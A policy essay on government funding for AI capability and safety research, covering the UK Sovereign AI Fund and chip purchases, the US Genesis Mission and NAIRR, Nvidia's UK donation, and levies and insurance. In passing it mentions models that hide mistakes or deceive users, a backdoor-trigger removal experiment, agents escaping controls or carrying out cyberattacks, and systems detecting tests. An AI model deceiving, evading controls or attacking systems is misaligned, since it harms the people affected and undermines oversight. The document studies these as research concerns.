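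### The Sovereign AI Fund

The Sovereign AI Fund is Britain's main way of investing public money directly in AI companies. The UK government announced it in March 2026 with £500 million (*UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*), and it opened the following month. Kendall said it would also offer companies free time on Britain's largest public supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and help in winning government contracts. Its early investments included Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, one of the leading scientists behind DeepMind. The extra £60 million will extend the fund to robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing (Ingham, 2026, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*).

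A separate procurement scheme lets the state become an early customer for British start-ups. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced the scheme's first competitions, on problems ranging from hospital waiting lists to cyber security. According to Sovereign AI, the scheme has up to £180 million to spend over its lifetime, and the companies keep the intellectual property in what they develop. This makes the scheme attractive to companies, but other researchers may never get to use the results, as they usually can with university grants.

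A serious concern with a fund of this kind is that it may pay for things that would have happened anyway. One of its investments, in the chip company OLIX, was part of a funding round worth at least £100 million, and a company that can raise that much may not need the state. The fund might still make a difference if its backing keeps a company in Britain or attracts investors who would otherwise have stayed away, but it is too early to tell whether it has done either. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves reported three investments and six companies supported in the fund's first months, but these figures don't show what the companies would have done without it.

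As an investor, the state could also set safety conditions, such as requiring any company it backs to let the AI Security Institute test its most capable models before release. Kendall's list of what the fund offers included no such condition. Without one, the fund mostly supports capability research and the businesses that use it, and its contribution to safety depends on whether British companies will be easier for Britain to influence.

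### Buying chips before they exist

Britain's AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 uses public purchasing to steer an industry. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* puts the plan at £1.1 billion, which a later release describes as combined public and private money. The largest part is £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, due in 2030. Of that £750 million, £400 million will buy new kinds of chips, including £150 million through an advance purchase commitment.

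The commitment is meant to help new chip companies attract investment. A chip can take years and millions of pounds to develop before anyone knows whether it works. Customers hesitate to buy an unproven chip, and investors hesitate to back a company without customers. If the government promises to be the first customer, the company can show investors that promise.

The government sets a technical specification in advance that requires the chips to outperform the best existing hardware at inference, which means running a trained model. It will install successful chips in the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing network for AI, where researchers will use them for many kinds of work. The companies learn how their chips perform outside the laboratory and gain users they can cite to other customers. A further £250 million will buy more specialised chips as the technology matures. In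 its *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, the UK government says it expects the supercomputer to have a core of established hardware, so the machine wouldn't depend entirely on new designs.

The plan also helps companies reach the point where they can compete for an order. It provides £120 million to design, develop and test new chips. At least £20 million of this expands a laboratory, run with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, where companies can prove that their hardware works. Another £45 million goes to training engineers. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor, will manage a fund for British hardware companies, and the state-owned British Business Bank will invest up to £150 million in it.

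When the plan came out, it was unclear who could benefit from the £150 million. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) noted that the government had promised to buy from "innovative startups and British firms" without saying whether these were the same companies. On 6 December, some months later than the summer purchase promised in the plan, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million for three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The department expects them to create 450 jobs.

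The government already owned shares in two of the three winners. The Sovereign AI Fund had invested in OLIX in a round announced in August and in Fractile in November, so the state stands to gain financially from its own purchases. This makes it more important for the government to publish the specification and the test results, though there may be nothing wrong with the choice, since Britain has few companies of this type and the fund was looking for the best of them. So far the contracts show which companies officials believed in, and researchers will have to use the chips to find out whether they are better.

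Designing chips in Britain removes only part of the dependence on foreign suppliers, because Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced ones. The public funding is also small for this industry. The $50 billion in revenue that ministers often cite is what Britain would earn from 5% of a trillion-dollar chip market, not a forecast that it will win that share.

For AI governance, the specification matters more than the market share, because a buyer steers companies towards what it pays for. Here it pays for speed and efficiency. Cheaper inference makes AI more useful to everyone, including attackers. The plan covers security separately, through an £18 million research programme. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) reports that part of this programme will set up a laboratory for hardware that resists cyberattacks.

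In a future purchase commitment, the government could agree to buy only chips with tested protection against tampering or model theft. Every company competing for the contract, not just the winner, would then have a reason to develop such protection. Start-ups might struggle to meet a demanding security standard and a performance target at once, so the government would probably have to pay more or accept slower chips. Still, this is one of the clearer ways that funding for national capability could also bring some safety benefits. Public researchers also benefit from the computing power. Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, said the AI Security Institute would be among the public bodies with access to the new hardware.

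### The Genesis Mission

The United States has less reason to worry about foreign AI, since most of the leading companies are American. Its Genesis Mission mainly aims to use AI to speed up science. The White House announced the mission in November 2025 without a defined budget. In July 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House of Representatives committee that the government would spend $5 billion on it. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) quoted the goal as "the premier AI for science ecosystem in the world" and described the mission as an effort to promote American dominance in AI.

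According to the White House, the Genesis Mission money will go to research awards, funding opportunities, specialised scientific datasets and research facilities. Neither this list nor Kratsios's stated goal includes safety, so the mission as described is a capability programme. Some of the money could still improve safety, for instance if biologists used a new dataset to recognise dangerous pathogens, or if public laboratories trained scientists who later tested AI models for the government, but nobody is required to spend it that way.

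Kratsios said the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Total federal research funding is set to fall, so the pledge isn't an addition to American science. If an agency moves a grant from ordinary chemistry to chemistry with AI, the country gets more AI research and less ordinary chemistry. Some researchers will also qualify by describing already planned work as AI research. The pledge is well above the $2.8 billion the government requested for AI research in fiscal year 2026, but the two figures may overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

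The mission could still give the government some influence over AI companies. Good scientific data is scarce, and federal agencies hold a lot of it. An agency could let a company train on its data on condition that government scientists can test the resulting model, especially for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The science programme would then also work as a form of conditional funding, at little extra cost.

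### Do national programmes feed a race?

Critics fear that national AI programmes feed a race between states, and Kendall's speech offers some evidence for this. Kendall said that China was spending on semiconductors to catch up and the United States on autonomous weapons to stay ahead, and observed that rival countries rush to be first with any new technology. Kendall concluded that Britain should spend more as well. If every government reasons this way, each one's spending gives the others a reason to spend more.

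The result could be dangerous for the same reasons as in Gan's model, where AI companies fear losing the prize and ignore most of the harm they would do to others. A government has more reason for caution than a company because a catastrophe would kill its own citizens, but it may still give little weight to people abroad. It may also believe that coming second is itself dangerous, which few companies could say about losing a market.

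Some AI races are more worrying than others. In March 2026 the British government promised to "win the AI race", by which it meant adopting AI faster than the other G7 countries. A hospital that adopts a scheduling system sooner puts little pressure on anyone to skip safety tests. China is more likely to respond to an American programme for dominance in AI.

Defensive programmes can also alarm other states. Scholars of international relations describe a security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence, and both end up less safe. Britain's new vulnerability centre could create this problem, because a tool that finds flaws in British power stations can also find them in foreign ones, and other governments have only Britain's word for how it will use the tool.

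Kendall answered that staying out would be worse because other countries would go on to exploit the technology at Britain's expense, and called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. This is a fair objection to Britain pausing alone, but it doesn't answer a proposal for the leading countries to slow down together, which Kendall did not discuss in the speech.

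Even a government that wants everyone to slow down needs some AI capability of its own. If several countries agreed not to release models above a certain level of hacking ability, each would need people to measure that ability, computers to run the tests, and a way to detect large training runs that other countries had not declared. A government without these would have to trust its rivals, or the companies it was supposed to be checking. The AI Security Institute's work on Mythos shows that a state can build part of this expertise, though checking a company that has announced its results is much easier than checking a rival state with something to hide.

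However, this reply justifies only some of the spending that governments use it to defend. Checking an agreement takes testers, computing power and secure hardware, but not a robotics industry. In the British package, the reply gives strong support to funding the AI Security Institute but hardly any to the Sovereign AI Fund. It also supports little of the American Genesis Mission as the White House has described it.

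Bargaining is different, because it may require having something that other countries want. Kendall's plan to make Britain indispensable is meant to provide this, and a chip that foreign data centres relied on might do so. But such leverage works only if Britain is prepared to withhold the chips, and once other countries believe it would, they have a reason to build their own. Britain's spending is probably too small to speed up the race much, but it may also be too small to buy much leverage, except in testing, where Britain already has a reputation. Kendall's proposal to invest jointly with other middle-sized powers might increase that leverage, since together they could offer more than any could alone.

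Governments can also choose programmes whose benefits their rivals share. If the AI Biosecurity Lab detects an outbreak early, China is safer too and has no reason to respond with a hostile programme. If the vulnerability centre reports the flaws it finds to the software's makers, everyone who uses the software gets the repair, including people in rival countries. But if it keeps some flaws secret, other governments will assume that British spies want to use them.

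## The case for research capacity outside the companies

Some supporters of public funding care more about who employs AI researchers than about which country does the research. They want enough people who can study the most advanced AI without working for the companies that sell it. A company's safety staff usually know its models best, but the company decides what they study and whether they may publish. If they find out a few weeks before a launch that a model hides its mistakes from users, the company has a strong reason to keep the finding quiet.

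Researchers who leave a company still depend on whoever funds their work. The British government now owns shares in AI companies, so it may not welcome bad news about them either. University researchers also have to please their funders. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, although its budget was steady, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer argue that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may pursue what is fundable over what they consider most important. Even so, a professor with a secure post and several possible funders risks less by criticising one of them than an employee does by criticising an employer.

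### What outsiders cannot study

University researchers have far less computing power than companies. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university. The computing power used to train such models has been doubling roughly every five months.

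Four GPUs are enough to test a small model or adapt it to a new task, but far too few to train a large one from scratch, which some safety questions require. For example, a researcher might want to know when during training a model starts to deceive people, and whether different training data would have prevented it. To find out, someone has to train the model several times, changing one thing each time.

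Outsiders also lack full access to the models. Most frontier companies let customers send questions to a model and receive answers, but don't release the model itself. A researcher can see a dangerous answer but can't examine the internal calculations that produced it. Outsiders usually can't study a model before the company adds safeguards, or study models that the company uses only internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Someone could steal it, or it could speed up AI research so much that people can no longer follow the work.

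Companies run schemes that give researchers free or cheaper access. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, examined 15 programmes and kept the ten that were open and explicitly covered AI. OpenAI and Anthropic run six of the ten. Two more, at the University of Toronto and Stanford, provide credits for Anthropic's Claude and Google's cloud. The remaining two are NAIRR and a scheme in Connecticut. A researcher who wants to look for faults in Claude may therefore have to ask Anthropic for help. A public grant that paid the normal price would remove that need, though the researcher would still have to accept Anthropic's terms of use.

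Pay makes the shortage worse, because frontier companies pay experienced researchers much more than universities can and also give them the computers and models they need. Governments can't match those salaries for many people, so they may do better to spend on computing equipment and access to models. Some researchers will accept lower pay if they can choose their own questions and have the means to answer them.

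*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law that would give outsiders something to study without making companies hand over their best models. Every company with a frontier model would have to publish a miniature version within three months. The company would train this version on the same data and on the larger model's answers. It would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, estimate that a miniature with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000 to make and host, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

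The proposal depends on whether a safety fix for the small model also works on the large one, and there is some evidence that it does. In one experiment, researchers gave a model with half a billion parameters a hidden trigger that made it misbehave, then found an adjustment to its internal workings that nearly always stopped the misbehavior. When they transferred the adjustment to models three and six times larger, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time, down from about 100%.

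However, a model with 3 billion parameters is tiny compared with the largest models, some of which have a trillion or more. In the experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, the largest model to receive such an adjustment had 8 billion. The small models would also lack some of the abilities that make frontier models dangerous, so researchers couldn't use them to study those abilities. And if safety fixes carry over from the small model to the large one, some attacks probably do too, though the proposal would let companies delay the release while they checked for this. Still, a researcher with four GPUs could do much more with a small model than with paid access to the original.

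### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to give researchers outside the companies computing power. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 told the NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force on the idea. The task force, made up of twelve experts from government, universities and private organisations, began work in June 2021 and proposed building the resource in phases. The NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, which it described as a two-year "proof-of-concept" for a full national system.

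The government supplied some of the machines. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists university supercomputers that the agency supports, such as Delta and Frontera, and the Department of Energy's Summit. Companies and non-profits offered the rest. The table shows some of their pledges that NSF lists.

| Contributor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
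| Nvidia | $30m, including $24m of cloud computing | General support, software and training workshops |
| Microsoft | $20m in cloud credits, plus access to leading models | Broad, including trustworthy AI and health research |
| Datavant | $2.6m in software and staff time | Linking health records while protecting privacy |
| Vocareum | $2.4m in software and cloud computing | Courses for 20,000 students |
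| OpenAI | Up to $1.25m, mostly in credits for its models | Up to $1m for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society; the rest for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for ten researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 hours of GPU time | Training a model for scientific research |

The pledges with a dollar value total about $57 million. Nvidia and Microsoft pledged nearly nine tenths of that amount, mostly in their own products. Some pledges left the NSF more choice than others over which projects to support. Nvidia's computing could go to many kinds of project, but Anthropic's offer could not help a researcher study whether Claude deceives its users.

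According to Nvidia, researchers on its part of the NAIRR pilot got at least four DGX machines to themselves for a month or more. A DGX machine normally holds eight GPUs, so four hold 32, eight times as many as the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. That is enough for serious experiments on existing open models, but far too little to train a model close to the frontier.

Demand for the pilot's resources exceeded supply from the start. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that when the NSF and the Department of Energy chose those projects in 2024, the NSF's director said reviewers had approved 50 but there weren't yet enough resources for all of them. The pilot has since grown, and Nvidia put the number of projects above 700 in June 2026. Allen and Taufer's figure for the first two and a half years is about 900, but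 it includes educators as well as research teams.

There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many of these projects concerned safety. The NSF said at the launch that the pilot would first support research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", along with uses in health care and sustainability. According to CDO Magazine, the first 35 projects included studies of the safety and security of language models, but others mapped thawing permafrost and identified farm pests. The NSF now lists four goals for NAIRR: faster discovery, a larger workforce, more computing capacity and, last, interpretability (the study of how models work inside), security and trust. NAIRR is mainly a science programme, and it helps safety researchers partly because they need the same computers as other researchers.

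A programme meant to check on AI companies would probably give more computing power to fewer teams than NAIRR does. NAIRR spreads its resources across all 50 states, which brings in people who would otherwise have no chance to do this work. But 20 teams with a thousand GPUs each could answer questions that 900 teams with a few dozen each cannot. Wide access is also hard to achieve. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of America's shared research computers between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

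On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would make NAIRR permanent by writing it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, warned that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". The committee also approved a bill on CAISI, the federal testing centre, but put off deciding the centre's funding. A law would make NAIRR harder to abolish but wouldn't guarantee its funding, which Congress decides separately.

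The NAIRR bill seems to have gone no further since then, but it may become part of a larger, more contentious bill. Obernolte has been working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that combines NAIRR and CAISI with safety provisions for frontier models and a measure that would override many state AI laws. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that nobody expected a vote on AI regulation soon.

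The NSF has gone ahead without the law, awarding $35 million in September 2026 for a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with its counterpart in Texas. Allen and Taufer write that the centre is now working out how a permanent resource will run. Its staff could, for instance, reserve some capacity for safety research without an act of Congress.

### Publicly funded open models

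Even with plenty of computing power, researchers can't see how a company trained its model. Some governments have therefore supported models whose makers publish how they trained them. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. Anyone can download the model, and its makers published the training code, the means to reconstruct the training data, and versions of the model saved at many points during training.

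A grant can pay someone to study a company's model, but it can't make the company reveal its training data and methods. When a model is public, the state or the universities it funds control the training data, the method and the terms of release. A researcher who wants to know whether Apertus, a public model, learned to flatter its users in its initial training or in later training can compare the saved versions from the two stages. For a closed model, the researcher would have to guess or rely on the company's explanation.

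More than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations worked together on an earlier model, BLOOM, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). The company Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French government subsidised their time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer.

Public models are weaker than the best commercial ones, so a study of how Apertus behaves may reveal little about a frontier model that can plan for days. Public models also go out of date. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that developers use a new model intensively when it comes out and quickly move on to the next. A government that pays for one model gets a useful research tool for a year or two, and has to pay again if it wants researchers to keep up. Because nobody can recall an open model once it is released, a government that released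 one as strong as the best commercial models would also be giving it to criminals.

### A CERN for AI

Supporters of a shared international laboratory often compare it to CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. No single university could afford CERN's accelerators, so many countries pay for them and their scientists share the results. Some supporters want a laboratory that studies only safety, while others want one that builds frontier models. In 2025, the European Commission made the same comparison for large computing centres it wanted to build with private companies.

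A laboratory of this kind would let its members decide together which models to train, who may use them and which results to keep secret. Grants leave these choices to each researcher or country. The members could agree, for instance, to share every safety finding with all of them at once. They could also employ their own engineers for decades, and so rely less on companies for skilled staff as well as for machines.

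The comparison with physics is weaker than it sounds. No company was trying to build a larger accelerator than CERN's, whereas an AI laboratory would have to compete with rich companies for chips and people. Its members would also have to decide whether to admit China. The Chinese government might see a laboratory without China as a rival programme, but including China would make it harder to keep dangerous results from a military competitor. A laboratory that works only on safety would avoid some of these problems, because it would need less computing power and could share more of its results.

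### A single state-backed project

The most extreme proposal is for a government to take over the development of frontier AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the United States should pursue it.

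The answer includes seven safety features, drawn from interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The most important is a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject new training runs. Staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and whenever the effective computing power behind it rose by a set factor. Effective computing power also counts improvements in method. In 2025 AI companies' own policies required new tests after increases ranging from twofold, at OpenAI, to sixfold, at Google DeepMind. Both the project's senior leaders and its technical staff could stop the work in an emergency. Before moving to the next stage, the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe.

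Speed matters in this plan because a late warning is useless. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to urgent threats. The system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The project would also give staff a formal way to dispute a decision, with a representative who could speak for them to keep them anonymous.

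A grant can pay for evidence that a model is dangerous, but the board could halt the model's training. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might also be able to use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to direct so much of the country's computing power to the project that private companies could no longer train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the act could go that far.

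The plan fits badly with the aim of independent scrutiny. The board, the auditors and the staff who measure risk would all belong to the project they were checking, and secrecy would shut out most university researchers. The government would be under pressure to beat its rivals, just as companies are now. Congress could protect the board by making its members hard to dismiss, but a president who thought China was about to win might look for a way around that protection. Independent researchers could at least argue in public with a company that ignored their warnings.

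### Computers on loan from the companies

NAIRR and most British schemes rely on large technology companies to some extent, and critics think this defeats the schemes' purpose. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of the technology industry, made this argument in 2021, when the task force was still planning NAIRR. If the government rents computers from the largest cloud companies, public money meant to reduce their dominance becomes their revenue. Students also learn those companies' tools and keep using them in later jobs.

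Donations avoid the first problem but make the second one worse. The donor can choose which topics to support and stop giving. Researchers who need more credits next year have a reason to be careful about what they publish this year, even if the donor never threatens them. The donor also gets recognition for supporting independent science.

Nvidia's offer to Britain in October 2026 is a good test of these worries. Targeted News Service's copy of the company's announcement, dated 13 October, describes "a compute donation valued at $250 million over five years" for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reported that Nvidia would provide $50 million of computing a year, most of it for the wider research community. Some will go to Imperial College London and to two new laboratories, BOLD, led by Oxford,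 and SOFAIR, led by University College London.

Researchers will receive Nvidia's $250 million donation for AI safety in the UK as computing, not cash. British cloud companies that work with Nvidia will provide the computing, but Nvidia hasn't chosen them or settled the commercial terms, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). If Nvidia pays these companies for the use of machines that run on its chips, some of the donation will support demand for its own product. The research may be just as good, but $250 million would then be a poor measure of what Nvidia is giving up.

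The offer also gives Nvidia some influence over what researchers study. The planned work includes tests involving OpenShell and Sentry, Nvidia's technologies for making AI agents safer. Outside tests of these tools are useful and may well find faults. But a university team with free computing for work on Nvidia's tools has less reason to study a competitor's approach. Nvidia also plans to invest in five British start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), so the donation is part of a wider business plan for the country.

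Some of the recipients work on capabilities as well as safety. BOLD develops AI systems that keep learning and adapt to people, while SOFAIR designs new kinds of open models. Nvidia said the donated computing would be only for safety and security research. Outsiders can't yet check how well this restriction will work. In *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, Carrillo (2026) wrote in Imperial's student newspaper that the college had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit.

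How much the conflict of interest matters depends on the research question. Nvidia has little to lose if a university shows that an OpenAI or Anthropic agent can escape its controls, so Nvidia's computers suit that work better than credits from either company would. Nvidia has much more to lose from research that supports limiting chip sales or putting devices in chips that let governments monitor large training runs. Researchers who study those questions would be wise to use computers from another source.

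The strongest reply to the critics is that most researchers have no independent computing capacity to fall back on. The NSF argues that NAIRR fills a gap that "neither the private sector nor government can address alone". The British government had already promised BOLD and SOFAIR up to £60 million over six years, and Nvidia's computing adds to that. If the universities refused the computing, they would do less safety research, and the chips would probably go to paying customers.

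Owning a supercomputer is much safer than borrowing one, although public ownership doesn't remove the dependence on Nvidia. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* notes that Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, contains 5,400 of the company's chips. Nvidia can charge more for the next supercomputer, but it can't easily switch off the present one in response to research it dislikes, whereas a donor who provides computing month by month can stop at any time.

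Governments can therefore accept donations and still protect researchers from the donors. A public body can decide who gets the computing power, as the NSF does for much of NAIRR, and the contract can deny the donor any right to see or approve results before publication. A commitment for the full five years would matter as much, because the donor couldn't punish a critic by cutting off access early. Nvidia hasn't set its terms yet, so the British universities still have time to ask for these protections.

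## The case that research money cannot replace rules

Even if the British universities get every protection they could ask of Nvidia, their researchers can't force a company to act on what they find. If they show that a company's AI agent can escape its controls, the company can go on selling it. Sceptics of public research funding often start from this limit, but they disagree about what governments should do. Some want binding laws, and don't object to research funding as long as it doesn't delay those laws. Others want AI companies, rather than the public, to pay for making AI safe. Still others think officials are poor judges of research and would let companies and donors choose what to fund.

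These positions lead to different policies. Funding government grants with a tax on AI companies would please people who object to taxpayers paying for them. It would not satisfy those who want laws, and it would annoy those who distrust officials' choices.

### Research as a reason to wait

A grant programme is easier to announce than a law, because the recipients welcome the money and no company has to change anything. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe an example from US acid rain policy in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain. For most of that decade the Reagan administration opposed new limits on the power-plant emissions that cause it, arguing that more research was needed, although scientists already understood the main cause. Congress passed the limits in 1990.

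Britain in the autumn of 2026 looks a little similar. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described growing pressure for a law on frontier AI, partly because of reports that American companies' AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Sixteen days after Breese's article, the government announced its AI spending package, and HM Treasury listed Narayan among the ministers behind it.

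The timing fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because Narayan's stated reasons for not legislating had nothing to do with research. The minister said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese pointed out that a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Neither Britain's lack of energy and data centres nor its copyright law does much to protect people there from a model trained in California. But if ministers would have refused a bill anyway, cancelling the grants would have left Britain with less research and still no law. A government can also fund research and legislate, as the European Union did when it passed its AI Act while paying for AI research.

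A successful voluntary scheme may delay legislation more than a grant does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the AI Security Institute highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and has recruited skilled staff for less than companies pay. Yet it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its early access has come under threat. Ministers may hesitate to require by law what companies now provide voluntarily, for fear of damaging the relationship. If a company then withdrew, the institute would keep its staff and budget but could no longer test that company's models before release.

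Sceptics who worry about delay should therefore want legal powers to accompany the institute's funding, rather than want the funding cut. Parliament could, for example, fund the institute for five years and in the same act give it the right to test any frontier model on sale in Britain. Grant conditions are weaker because they bind only companies that want the grants.

### Making the companies pay

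The idea that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it has a long history in environmental policy. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle in its *Guiding Principles Concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972). Under this principle, a polluter pays for the measures that public authorities consider necessary to keep the environment in an acceptable state. The product's price then includes this cost, and governments should not hide it with subsidies that seriously distort trade.

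For AI, the principle concerns prices as well as fairness. If taxpayers fund the research that makes an AI agent safe enough to sell, the developer's shareholders keep the profit without paying the full cost of the product. The price also leaves out the cost of that research, so customers use the agent more than they would if the price included it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI developers should pay damages for some kinds of harm even when nobody can show they were careless. He also argues that they should pay extra damages after an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, because after a real catastrophe there might be no company left to sue or no court to hear the case. A developer that expected to pay these damages would have a reason to do more safety research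 itself.

In 1974 the OECD accepted that governments could help pay for experiments with new pollution-control technology without necessarily breaking the polluter-pays principle. The same exception makes sense for exploratory safety research, which benefits many people besides the company that caused the problem. There is also a practical reason for public funding, since a British levy can't easily reach a foreign developer whose model anyone can download, but people in Britain still need protection from that model.

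A levy can raise money from an industry without giving companies a reason to be careful. Trout cites the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, an American fund that compensates victims of oil spills mainly from a fixed tax on each barrel. A careful oil company pays the same rate as a reckless one, so Trout thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The tax on AI chips that Jones brought up has a similar weakness, because a developer that tested its models thoroughly would pay as much per chip as one that didn't.

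### Subsidies, fines and audits in one model

Tsoy's model of one AI supplier and several competing firms can be used to compare subsidies with fines and audits. The supplier first chooses how much safety training to do, and each firm can then add more. When the AI system misbehaves, only the firms lose money, through penalties or damage to their reputation. The supplier invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer system.

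Each firm aims for a certain level of safety and buys only what the supplier has not already provided. Its own investment is

k = max(0, T − n^ρ),

where T is the firm's target and n is the amount of safety data the supplier uses. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the supplier's general data suits the firm's work less well than data of its own. The target is higher when accidents cost more, and lower when safety data is expensive.

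This means that public subsidies can crowd out private money. Suppose a firm's safety target is 100 and the supplier's training is worth 40 to it, so the firm adds 60. If the government pays the supplier to do more and its training becomes worth 70, the firm cuts its own contribution to 30 and total safety stays at 100. A subsidy to the firm would work better in this case, because cheaper safety training raises the firm's target. Subsidising the supplier increases total safety only when the supplier already does so much that the firms add nothing.

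The table compares the options in Tsoy's model.

| Option | Effect on total safety investment | Effect on profits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | Rises if the minimum is above what the firms already reach | Industry profit can rise or fall | Firms may stop using AI if the rule is too strict |
| Audits that set a minimum for the supplier's model | Never falls, but may replace training the firms would have done | Industry profit can rise if the minimum is moderate | The supplier may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
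| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | Firms may adopt AI more slowly |
| Subsidy to the firms | Rises if they do safety training of their own | Rise | Costs public money |
| Subsidy to the supplier | Rises if the firms do none of their own | Rise | Costs public money |

Fines and audits look like better value for taxpayers, while subsidies burden the industry less. However, in a model with one supplier and one firm, Laufer and colleagues (2025) found that a weak safety rule could backfire and lower investment. Tsoy, whose model includes competition between firms, finds no such effect.

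Tsoy also suggests combining a subsidy with the polluter-pays principle. Separate fee negotiations leave the supplier with only part of the gain from its safety training, so the government could tax the companies and use the revenue to cover part of a subsidy to the supplier.

Tsoy's model favours rules by assuming that enforcement is perfect and that the regulator can design an audit that works at a fixed administrative cost, although real AI systems can often detect when they are being tested. The model also assumes that all firms are alike and that none can use AI to drive the others out of business. It leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason many people want governments to fund safety research.

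Another assumption, which matters even more for research policy, is that "safety investment" means buying more data for existing methods, such as training on human ratings. In the model, more data reduces accidents predictably, so a regulator can demand more of it without anyone having to discover anything new.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes a law that could pay for some discoveries without taxpayers' money. It would require the few developers at the frontier to insure against named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, for about $2 billion or more. They couldn't use subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, as the largest would otherwise do. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the developers failed to agree,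 the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from anything that makes a claim less likely. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and insurers later lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Competition weakens this incentive, because once one insurer has made its customers safer, a rival can offer them lower premiums. A single insurer for the whole frontier AI industry would have no such rival. If it paid for a better way to control untrustworthy AI agents, it would keep the savings from fewer accidents. Every developer would have contributed through its premiums, so the law would in effect force competitors to fund research jointly.

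The American nuclear industry is a partial precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. They also have a mutual insurer, which uses the inspections to set premiums and insures only members of the inspection body. But before the accident, the operators already had liability insurance from a company they did not own. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do more to prevent accidents, but admits it is hard to know what would have happened without the earlier insurance.

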